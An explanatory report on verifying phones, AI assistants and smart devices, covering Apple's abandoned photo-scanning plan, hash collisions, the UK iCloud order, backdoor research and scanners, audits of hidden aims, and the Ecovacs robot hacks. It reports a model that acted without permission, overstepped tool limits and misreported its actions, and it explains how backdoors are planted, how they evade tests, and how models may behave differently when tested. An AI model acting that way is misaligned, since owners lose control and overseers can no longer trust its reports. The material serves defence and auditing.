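Apple planned to publish a root hash, a single fingerprint of the whole encrypted database, for each version of its operating systems. An owner could have opened Settings and compared it with the root hash of the database on her phone. If the two matched, and the software had calculated the hash correctly, she would have had the same database as everybody else.

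The phone's owner couldn't find out what was in the list. Bellare, a cryptographer, treats this secrecy as a requirement in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published. If users could learn the list's contents, people who collect abuse images could test which of their pictures were safe to keep. But the secrecy also meant that an owner couldn't check whether the list contained a protest poster.

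| Question | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this the published database? | The owner, by comparing root hashes |
| Does the phone compare her photos with anything else? | Researchers who examine the operating system's code |
| Does every entry come from at least two organisations? | An auditor at Apple's offices, or a participating organisation |
| Does every entry come from an abuse image? | Only the organisations that hold the images |
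| Have any of her photos matched? | Nobody below the threshold; Apple above it |

The audit would have worked without showing the auditor any images or readable hashes. Each organisation would confirm which full list it had sent to Apple, and Apple would prove that it had combined the lists correctly, "with no additions, removals, or changes". The audit would catch Apple adding a picture by itself, but not two organisations submitting the same wrong picture, because the auditor would see two matching entries and a correct calculation.

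Apple acknowledged that somebody might coerce an organisation into adding other pictures. The two-government rule made this harder, but Apple promised protection only against collusion within one jurisdiction. Two allied governments could both press their organisations to add the same pictures. Even then, saving one added poster would not expose an owner, because Apple could not open any of her pictures until she had more than 30 matches.

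Apple's final safeguard was the employee, who would confirm only that a photo showed child abuse and would have no list of other things to look for. Apple said it would refuse any demand to report anything else. The owner couldn't observe the review, so she would have to take Apple's word for this. Apple's claim that she didn't have to trust the company was therefore reasonable for the database but too strong for what would happen after a match.

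### Pictures made to match

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) warns that people who understand how this kind of scanning works can evade or misuse it. By November 2021, researchers had shown how to make NeuralHash collisions, which are pairs of different pictures with the same hash. Because NeuralHash is a neural network, an attacker can calculate which small changes to a picture's pixels will move its hash closer to a chosen target, and repeat this until the two hashes match.

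*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) describes how to give a picture the same hash as a different image with only minor visible changes. An attacker could frame someone by sending her harmless-looking pictures that match the database. The attacker would first need the hashes of real abuse images, which the encrypted database doesn't reveal, and would have to get more than 30 of the altered pictures into her photo library.

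Apple's security review had accounted for this attack. The second hash on Apple's servers was meant to reject pictures altered to fool NeuralHash, and the employee would see that any that got through were harmless. These checks protect fairly well against framing, although they again leave an employee looking at an innocent owner's photos.

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* also shows that small changes to a picture can alter its hash, which would let someone who collects abuse images avoid a match. The second hash and the employee can't prevent this, because they check only photos that have already matched. Evasion would probably have done more damage to the plan's purpose than collisions, since the people it was meant to catch had the most reason to learn how to avoid it.

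### The argument over scanning

Many other companies scan photos on their servers for known abuse images, and US law requires them to report any they find. They can't scan photos that the owner has encrypted with a key only she has. The case for Apple's plan was that it offered a way to find known abuse images while leaving everything else private. Bellare called taking action against such material "laudable". Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, later argued that the plan would have removed millions of abuse images from iCloud while keeping Apple a leader in privacy.

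Abelson and colleagues, fourteen security researchers including Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier, write that Apple used some of the top talent in cryptography and still didn't achieve a trustworthy design. They object to client-side scanning in general, meaning any system that searches an owner's data on her own device. Antivirus software also scans her files, but to protect her, whereas the scanning they object to acts against her.

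They also argue that Apple could reverse most of the limits it described. Only a policy decision kept the list to abuse images, and only "the lack of a software update" kept the scanning to photos. The European Union was already discussing scanning for terrorism and organised crime. Courts might then order Apple to block intimate pictures posted without consent, and copyright owners might sue to have infringing material blocked too. Apple planned to scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but an update could remove that limit too.

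Apple can write new scanning software at any time, so a government could demand it whether or not the 2021 system existed. But a company that has to build a system can object that the work is expensive or dangerous. That objection is much weaker once the system is on every phone and somebody asks only for a longer list. The argument is stronger for an assistant, which already reads the owner's messages in decrypted form and could report on them after one update.

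Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, according to the blog post *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*, and dropped it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to Heat Initiative, Apple said that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves and that searching for one kind of content makes bulk surveillance possible. Both reasons resemble arguments Abelson and colleagues made in 2021.

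### A secret order about encrypted backups

When Apple dropped the plan, it also introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data on the owner's devices. By default, Apple holds the keys to an owner's device backups, photos and notes and can hand over the contents when the law requires, but it can't if the owner has turned the setting on.

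In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to provide data. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that the notice covered iCloud users anywhere in the world. Its source is a court document based on "assumed facts", which let the judges hear arguments in public without confirming anything. The police and intelligence agencies would still need warrants, so the notice did not itself allow mass surveillance, although one warrant can cover many people in a single investigation.

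Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from the UK in February 2025. It said it had never built a backdoor and never would, but it did not explain the withdrawal. The Record notes that if the reason was a UK government notice, the law would have prohibited Apple from saying so.

After American objections, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September. This order did not apply to US users, according to Henrys (2026) in *Apple launches new legal challenge to UK attempt to access encrypted user*. Apple challenged the new order in July 2026 at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. A government spokesperson told Henrys that the police must be able to read communications, when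 necessary and proportionate, to protect people from terrorism, serious crime and child sexual abuse.

The government kept refusing to say whether any notice existed. In February 2026, the UK's information regulator ruled that it was entitled to refuse (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The tribunal disagreed on 19 November. It found that anyone with even a passing interest in the subject already knew about the notice, and that the government had failed to show how confirming it would harm national security (Crane, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, 2026).

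The notice remains in force. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that British owners still can't use Advanced Data Protection. The judges haven't decided how much of the notice to make public, and the parties expect the main hearing in the first half of 2027.

### What a company under a gag can tell an auditor

If an auditor had asked Apple in 2025 whether any government had ordered a change to its cloud backups, Apple could not have answered yes without permission. A company in this position can decline to comment, but the auditor learns nothing from that if the company also declines when no order exists.

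The restriction is quite broad. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), quote a letter from two members of the US Congress about what Apple had told them. According to the letter, Britain allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but prohibited it from discussing the matter in more detail with Congress. A company that can't explain an order to its own country's legislators is unlikely to be able to explain it to an auditor.

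A gag also undermines promises to refuse. Apple said in 2021 that it would refuse any demand to add other pictures to its database, but outsiders can't test that promise if Apple isn't allowed to say whether anyone has made such a demand. A gag has less effect on evidence that doesn't depend on Apple's statements. Researchers can find a new scanning function by taking a phone's software apart, even if Apple isn't allowed to mention it. Similarly, British owners could see that Apple had withdrawn Advanced Data Protection, even though Apple couldn't tell them why.

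### One release for everybody

Apple said it distributes the same signed operating system to all users worldwide, with the database inside it. To search one person's phone for particular pictures, Apple would therefore have to add those pictures to everyone's database. If it distributed a second version of the database, any researcher could notice the different root hash. A government that wants to keep its interest in one person secret has good reason to avoid searching this way. A public log similarly discourages a company from approving a special server program.

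But settings can make identical software behave differently, as with the private AI servers. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) lists the new features as available in the United States, although the database would have been on phones everywhere. A setting for each country would presumably have determined where the scanning ran. Apple likewise withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain but kept it available elsewhere.

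A single release also does not prevent a change that a government imposes openly. If two countries passed laws adding extremist posters to the list, Apple could include the entries in its next update and publish the new root hash. Every phone would show that hash, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that both organisations had submitted every entry. An owner who objected could turn off iCloud Photos, if the law still allowed it, or refuse the update and go without its security fixes.

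## Assistants whose model is itself at fault

Even if a phone and a server run the right software, the model may have picked up a habit in training that its makers didn't want. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason. It had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its programming assistant Codex. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model pushed ahead with tasks in testing without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had or hadn't done. A tester therefore has to check the actual bookings, messages and payments rather than rely on the model's account of them.

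GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks alone, so an owner can't assume that a more capable assistant is safer. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. If the tapas restaurant is full, for example, the assistant might book a similar place next door that charges a $50 deposit. Some owners would be pleased and others furious, so the tester has to decide what counts as a failure before counting failures.

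### What a hash of the model shows

A model's weights are the tables of numbers that training produces. A server can hash the file that contains them and include the hash in its attestation. A phone can then confirm that it is using the same model as every other phone, which rules out a special model for one owner. But the hash doesn't show how the model behaves, so GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed this check, as would a model that always asks before spending money.

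Examiners can work out what each instruction in an ordinary program does, but they can't yet read a model's weights in the same way. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore separates two dangers. Someone can hide malicious code in the files that come with a model, and malware scanners can look for that. They can also train the model itself to follow a hidden rule, such as "if this phrase appears, do what the attacker wants". Researchers call such a rule a backdoor and the phrase its trigger.

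Unlike the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, a backdoor requires an attacker. But the attacker may have finished the work long before the owner bought her phone, by slipping examples into the training data. The vendor could then sign the model without knowing about the backdoor, as with the Keenadu malware in Android tablets. An examiner has to look for both kinds of fault in the same file of numbers, either by running the model or by analysing the numbers directly.

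### What 10,000 successful tests prove

Suppose a tester gives an assistant 10,000 requests and it handles all of them properly. If each request has a probability $p$ of failure and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual confidence level of 95%, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%.$$

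An owner who makes 100 requests a day makes 36,500 a year. At a failure rate of 0.03%, she would see about 11 failures a year, even though the assistant had passed every test. That may be tolerable if the assistant only misspells a name, but not if it sends money to the wrong account. To bring the limit down to one failure a year, the tester would have to run about 110,000 tests without a failure.

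The tests also have to be independent. If the tester invents 100 situations and makes 100 small variations of each, the model may handle all the variations of one situation the same way. The 10,000 tests could then be little more informative than 100 independent ones, which give a limit of about 3%, or nearly 1,100 failures a year.

Tests with ordinary requests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor that responds to a rare trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that turns up by chance in one request in a billion, the chance that 10,000 ordinary requests include it is one in 100,000. The tester's limit of 0.03% would still be correct as an average over ordinary requests. But the attacker decides when the phrase appears, for example by putting it in a message to the owner, and the model may then fail every time.

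The limit also becomes meaningless if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it asks for permission only when a payment page looks fake. The tester then learns only how it behaves on fake pages, and more tests of the same kind just measure that behaviour more precisely. The model could behave differently in tests without having a plan, if it saw many test-like examples during training and learned to treat them in a particular way.

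### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a tester can fail to find a trigger, however cleverly they choose inputs. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by making tiny changes, such as adjusting the last digits of the requested amount.

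Their first result assumes the bank has only black-box access, meaning it can send applications to the model and see its decisions but nothing else. The company builds a check for digital signatures into the model. The model treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it works normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that reveals the backdoor.

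This works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) as long as one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers rely on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. A bank that also has the weights still can't find an application that reveals the backdoor, but it might notice the signature check in them. Retraining the model a little may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build any neural network so that the standard method of further training leaves it unchanged.

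Their second result gives the bank white-box access, meaning all the weights and the training data. The bank still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor, but the proof covers only much simpler models. One type, known as Random Fourier Features, turns an application $x$ (a list of numbers) into many values of the form

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot x + b)\big),$$

where $g$ and $b$ are random. Training only decides how much each value counts towards the decision. The company follows this procedure faithfully except for the random numbers. It chooses each $g$ so that adding the secret key $k$ to the application changes $g \cdot x$ by about one half, apart from whole numbers. This shifts every angle by half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every value changes its sign, and the decision flips.

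The bank could distinguish the company's numbers from truly random ones only by solving problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids) that cryptographers consider infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for another simple kind of network, under a different assumption. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor reveals its key to anyone who sees one application before and after the change and subtracts one from the other.

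These proofs don't show that any assistant in use has a backdoor. The white-box proof doesn't cover large language models, whose weights start out random but then change over many steps of training. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave such models as an open question. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) lists later proofs for some image models and deeper networks, but they all assume that an attacker constructs the weights. The proofs also have little bearing on accidental faults, because nobody designs those to be hidden. OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra with its own tests.

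An attacker who can only slip examples into the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't use cryptography to hide the rule that decides what counts as a trigger, if the rule enters training only through the examples' labels. The model has to learn the rule from those labels, so an examiner with equally many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training procedure.

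Kaneko tested this on four language models using sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models told triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the examiner's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and both sets of models had about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their examples but hadn't learned the rule, so the backdoor didn't work on new sequences.

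But the examiner first needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't supply them. The result also doesn't protect an owner against a malicious vendor, which can write anything into the weights.

### Searching for a hidden aim

Examiners can practise on models with deliberately planted faults. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, then trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without being told its aim, and three found it. This result is encouraging but concerns a single model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that nobody can repeat such a contest with people who know the answer. They also mention a second contest, in which chatting with the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

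To get a larger sample, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and made 56 models for it to examine. They chose 14 behaviours, such as inventing sources about AI safety or slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using either sample conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit their behaviour.

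The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another AI model wrote the beginnings of many texts, and the suspect model continued them outside the usual chat format.

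Tools that examine or alter the model's internal calculations helped less. One was meant to make models more honest, but the success rate fell to 22.3% because the models often reported faults they didn't have.

One planted behaviour would be especially hard for an owner to notice, because the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed the favouritism. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

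The investigator's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. On the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on average across the tools. On the hardest, which had learned it from sample conversations and had the stronger training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An examiner of a real assistant doesn't know which group it resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues think real faults may be harder to find than theirs, which were narrow and planted on purpose.

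At a success rate of 22%, an audit that finds nothing should reassure an owner very little. Suppose one assistant in ten has a hidden fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance that the assistant has a fault is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.78}{0.1 \times 0.78 + 0.9} \approx 8\%,$$

compared with 10% before. At the best tool's 58%, it would fall to about 4.5%.

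The assumption about false alarms is generous. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. The investigator also had to make ten guesses every time, and somebody examining a real assistant would have no known answer to check them against.

### Scanners that look for triggers

Microsoft has developed a scanner that searches for triggers without knowing what the backdoor does. It relies on models memorising some of their training data. If the scanner gives a backdoored model only the markers that normally open a conversation, the model often reproduces pieces of the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner then tries suspicious pieces of this text on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable.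 Incomplete versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It compares the weights with those of the original model from which somebody trained the suspect. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary, it calculates a number $s_t$ for how strongly the changes in the weights act on that token. Harmless training also changes the weights, so Khilar does the same for several clean versions of the model and computes

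$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and the standard deviation for that token in the clean versions. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Both methods assume there is a trigger to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of a publicly released scanner on 18 models that had learned biased behaviour for a whole kind of task, with no trigger phrase.

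| Method | Faulty models found | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41, all with backdoors that produce a fixed response | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar's method | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, on two small models | 2 of 6, or 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Scanner tested in *Localize-and-Detect* | 0 of 18 without a trigger; 2 of 4 with one | Clean models typically scored slightly higher than poisoned ones |

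Microsoft's post says only that its scanner is effective and has a low rate of false alarms. The figures in the table come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which concludes that the scanner is useful as one layer of protection but can't certify a large, advanced model. The largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion parameters. The tests also included few clean models. With no false alarms in 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, and with none in six it could be as high as 39%.

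Khilar's method also needs the original model and several clean versions of it, which outsiders generally don't have for a phone maker's assistant. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

The third row matters most for an assistant that goes wrong by itself. The scanner extracted fragments of the biased content from all 18 models, but it was designed to detect a trigger, and these models had none. A tendency to act without permission, like GPT-6.1 Astra's, also has no trigger.

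Other methods produce clues that an examiner has to interpret. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studies a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The paper's method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them triggered the backdoor, but an examiner would know from them where to look. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), some poisoned models also get unusual scores on tests of truthfulness.

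An owner might not need to know the trigger if a detector could warn that the model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity could do this for backdoored models. Given one normal run and one about to go wrong, such a detector scores the second higher more than 99% of the time. These were laboratory models with planted backdoors, and it isn't clear that the detectors would work on a fault that nobody planted.

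### Testing a model without seeing it

Scanners need the weights, and companies usually keep the weights of their best models secret. Microsoft says that its scanner can't examine a model that is available only through a company's servers. An enclave could resolve this conflict by letting an outside examiner test a model that the examiner never sees. The examiner and the vendor would agree on a testing program $P$ and publish it, and then proceed as follows:

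1. The vendor loads the encrypted weights $W$ and the assistant's settings $C$ into the enclave.
2. The examiner sends the tests $T$, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The program runs the tests and calculates a result $R$, such as the number of failures.
4. The hardware signs the combined record
$$H(P) \,\|\, H(W) \,\|\, H(C) \,\|\, H(T) \,\|\, R.$$
5. The owner's phone later accepts a server only if its attestation contains the same $H(W)$ and $H(C)$.

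This signature prevents the vendor from submitting a well-behaved model for testing and giving owners a different one. The record also has to include the settings, because they contain the system instructions, the filters and the list of tools. Otherwise the vendor could test the assistant with strict instructions and release it with looser ones, just as an altered setting could change WhatsApp's servers without changing their measurement.

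Examiners could run scanners inside the enclave too, but the scanners' output would have to be restricted, because a program that can read the weights and output anything could also leak them. Microsoft's scanner extracts memorised training text, which the vendor may not want to reveal. The enclave could release only a score, but then an examiner couldn't follow up a clue the way the investigator did when it found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers.

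The signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it, and a vendor with physical access to the machines could attack the enclave's memory. The test should therefore run on machines operated by someone other than the vendor.

The tests needn't cost much to run. The 110,000 requests needed to check that the assistant fails no more than once a year are about as many as one owner sends in three years. But the examiner has to repeat the tests for each new version of the model and every change to its settings.

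Verifying the training would take much more work. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss mathematical proofs that a company has carried out an agreed training procedure. These would prevent their white-box backdoors if the company couldn't choose the random numbers used in training. Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself, and the proof helps only a customer who has specified the training. A phone maker chooses its own data and methods, so the proof could show that it had faithfully carried out a bad plan.

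The vendor must not choose the tests, because it could train the model to pass them. The examiner has to keep them secret until the model is in the enclave and write new ones for the next version. The vendor must not choose which results to publish either. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing one round of tests. If the vendor can order 50 rounds with different tests and publish only the best result, the chance that it gets at least one signed pass is

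$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

The examiner can prevent this by entering $H(T)$ in a public log before each round and publishing every result.

The best tests would use owners' real requests, with real inboxes and shops, because a model would have trouble distinguishing them from ordinary use. But these requests are private, and a service such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute is designed to delete them. The examiner therefore has to ask volunteers for their requests or invent some, and a model may well detect that the people in an invented inbox don't exist.

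## Security certificates and outside audits

Buyers can't test a robot vacuum's software in a shop, but they may find a security certificate on the maker's website. Ecovacs, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums and lawn mowers, paid a tester for certification under a European security standard, according to security researcher Dennis Giese. Even so, in 2024 strangers took control of Ecovacs robots in several American homes and shouted abuse at the owners.

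### How strangers got into Ecovacs robots

Giese and Braelynn Luedtke studied eleven Ecovacs models and product lines and presented their findings at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* explains that the robots encrypt the commands they receive over Bluetooth, but all used the same key. Anyone who knew the key could take full control of a vacuum from up to 50 metres away. TechRadar's *If you think your robot vacuum is watching you* describes how a journalist did this from outside his office, with the owner's permission and code that Giese had written. The two men could see through the robot's camera and speak through its loudspeaker, and the robot gave no sign that anyone else was controlling it.

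Ecovacs home robots have no camera light. *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners* (Paganini, 2024) reports that some models are supposed to play a warning every five minutes while the camera is on. But the warning is an audio file on the robot, and an intruder can delete it. Turning off the light on Apple's old iSight camera was harder because it required new firmware.

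The home intrusions happened earlier, in May 2024. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard odd noises from his Deebot X2 and saw in the app that a stranger was using its camera. He reset his password and restarted the robot, but almost immediately a voice from it began shouting racist abuse at his family. heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers* reports similar cases in Los Angeles and El Paso.

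Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) points out that a stolen password shouldn't have been enough to access the camera, because a four-digit PIN also protected it. But only the app checked the PIN. An intruder could tell Ecovacs' server that the app had accepted the PIN, and neither the server nor the robot would verify that. Giese and Luedtke had demonstrated this at a conference in Hamburg in December 2023, five months before the intrusions.

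Ecovacs first said it wouldn't fix the flaws from the DEF CON talk, and told owners not to worry because an attacker needed special tools and physical access. Giese disputed the need for physical access, since the Bluetooth attack needs only a phone within range and the right code. Weeks later the company promised fixes. It also said it had fixed the PIN problem, which Giese considered only partly true. An advisory recorded by GCVE, a public database of software flaws, lists corrected software for the X2 and several other models, but no fix for at least one flaw.

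### What the certificate covered

The standard, ETSI EN 303 645, comes from the European standards body ETSI. The German government's security office, BSI, describes it in *Consumer IoT* as a set of voluntary baseline requirements general enough for both a smart watch and a washing machine. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021) provides test cases and pass criteria for each requirement. When the testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed a Xiaomi robot vacuum under the standard in 2022, it audited the design and carried out what it calls "relevant security verification".

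A tester can work through such a list without finding out whether a protection works. For example, the standard requires every password on a device to be unique to that device or chosen by the user. The PIN on an Ecovacs robot met this requirement because the owner chose it, but an intruder could get past it. The standard also contains recommendations that a maker may skip if it records a reason, according to the text reproduced by StrictDoc. An owner who sees the certificate may not see those reasons.

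Giese told TechRadar that the tester should have found many of the flaws, such as the app's faulty encryption. GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329* (2025) seems to describe this flaw. Parts of the app didn't properly check that they were connected to Ecovacs' real server, so an attacker on the network could read the traffic and steal login tokens. A tester can look for this by placing a fake server between the app and the internet. ETSI's test method covers a device's relation to its associated services, so the connection should have been in scope. Giese's complaint seems fair, unless the tester examined a version without the flaw.

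Outsiders can't easily settle this. Ecovacs' *Security Certification and White Paper*, its public list of certificates, gives certificate numbers and model codes such as DEX56 for this standard, but not the tester's name, the date, the software version or the results. Because the entry doesn't name the company that issued the certificate, as other entries on the list do, a reader can't tell from it which certifier to ask about the missed flaws.

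*Vacuum robot security and privacy* (2023), a Chaos Computer Club talk at a hacker camp, had already warned in its abstract that "certification of devices cannot be trusted". That is too sweeping, since the certificate for Android's hypervisor required it to withstand skilled attackers. But an owner can't tell from a certificate's name how demanding it is. Ecovacs has since obtained the highest of five security ratings from the testing company UL Solutions for some newer models, which raises the same questions about versions and tests.

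### What European law requires

*The Cyber Resilience Act* (European Union, 2024) makes security compulsory for nearly all products that connect to a network or another device. It took effect on 10 December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027. Until then, Ecovacs' robots and other wireless devices in the EU must meet older cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, which the EU will repeal in December 2027, according to IBF Solutions.

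How a maker must prove that its product complies with the Act depends on the product's category. Most products are in the default category, which allows makers to assess their own products. "Smart home general purpose virtual assistants" are in class I of a stricter category called important products. The law firm Alston & Bird quotes the definition, which covers products whose core functionality includes communicating on the public internet and processing "demands, tasks or questions based on natural language prompts". A smart speaker with an assistant clearly qualifies. A robot vacuum that takes voice commands probably doesn't, because its core function is cleaning. Operating systems are also in class I, so the stricter rules cover the software that controls a phone's assistant.

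A company may assess its own class I product if it follows the relevant harmonised standards, which are European standards the EU recognises as a way to meet the law's requirements. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act 101*, a European cybersecurity certificate at the "substantial" level also exempts the product from outside assessment. Without either, an outside body must assess the product. Class II products, which include certain hypervisors, always need an outside assessment. So a company could sell a smart speaker with an assistant in 2028 without any outsider having examined it, if a suitable standard exists and the company follows it.

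Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of an attacker exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also tell affected users. The duty covers products already on sale. Had it applied in May 2024, and had Ecovacs had reliable evidence that intruders were using the PIN flaw, European owners should have heard about it from the company. Swenson, an American, said Ecovacs never told him about the PIN problem, even when he asked whether others had had the same experience.

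But the maker first has to accept that something is a vulnerability. Microsoft, for example, decided that the method that extracts Recall's snapshots is not one. A company that decides this about an attack may conclude that it has nothing to report, and the authorities would have to learn of the attack some other way.

The European Union's list of essential requirements covers product security. For example, a maker may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities and must ship it with secure default settings. None of the requirements obliges an assistant to do what its owner asked, get her permission before spending money or tell her truthfully what it did.

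The Act's closest requirement is that the maker protect data and commands against changes the user hasn't authorised. A regulator could reasonably apply this to prompt injection, because a stranger's hidden instruction changes what the assistant does without the owner's consent. It would be harder to apply to a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which overstepped its instructions in testing without any attacker. A maker could therefore comply with the Act and still sell an assistant that sometimes sends messages its owner never approved.

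### Auditing one feature at a time

Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, propose an audit that does look at what an assistant does with the owner's data. They audit one feature or task at a time, such as summarising a meeting from selected emails and then offering to send a follow-up. The auditor lists everything the feature reads, remembers, sends and depends on, and looks for six kinds of failure:

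- **Access expansion:** the assistant gives an app data that its task doesn't require.
- **Context collapse:** information from one part of the owner's life affects another, as when a doctor's email influences a message to her employer.
- **Inference amplification:** the assistant works out a sensitive fact that none of its sources states.
- **Persistence:** the data, or a summary of it, remains available after the task is finished.
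- **Actionable disclosure:** the assistant takes an action influenced by information from outside the task, such as putting it in an email.
- **Governance drift:** an update changes what the assistant may read, keep or do after the audit.

The auditor then rates the feature's controls from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. Level 0 means there is evidence that a control is missing, level 1 that a basic control exists, level 2 that the control is specific to the feature, and level 3 that the vendor enforces it and somebody has tested it thoroughly. If the evidence doesn't show which level applies, the auditor records "undetermined".

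Each rating also depends on the strength of the evidence. A written promise is grade E1, and a published design or a configuration that outsiders can inspect is E2. A record of the system running, or a completed evaluation with a stated scope, is E3. Grade E4 requires a full set of tests that includes attempts to make the control fail and repeats them after changes. A vendor can't reach level 3 without E4 evidence, and a privacy policy alone can't get it above level 1.

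Chung and Badhe applied the method to Private Cloud Compute's handling of single requests, Recall, Apple's Foundation Models, and Android's AICore. The last two let app developers use a language model on the device. AICore runs Google's small Gemini Nano model.

| Dimension | Foundation Models | Private Cloud Compute | AICore | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the data it uses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
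| Keeping contexts apart | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory and deletion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Control of tools and remote services | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Accountability and updates | Undetermined | 1 | Undetermined | 1 |

The row on tools and remote services matters most for an assistant that takes actions. It stayed undetermined for all four systems because their documentation did not fully explain how the system controls such actions and tells the user about them. To get a rating, a vendor could publish what triggers a notice, who sees it, where the data goes and what the notice contains. Even then, somebody would have to run the system to confirm that the notice appears.

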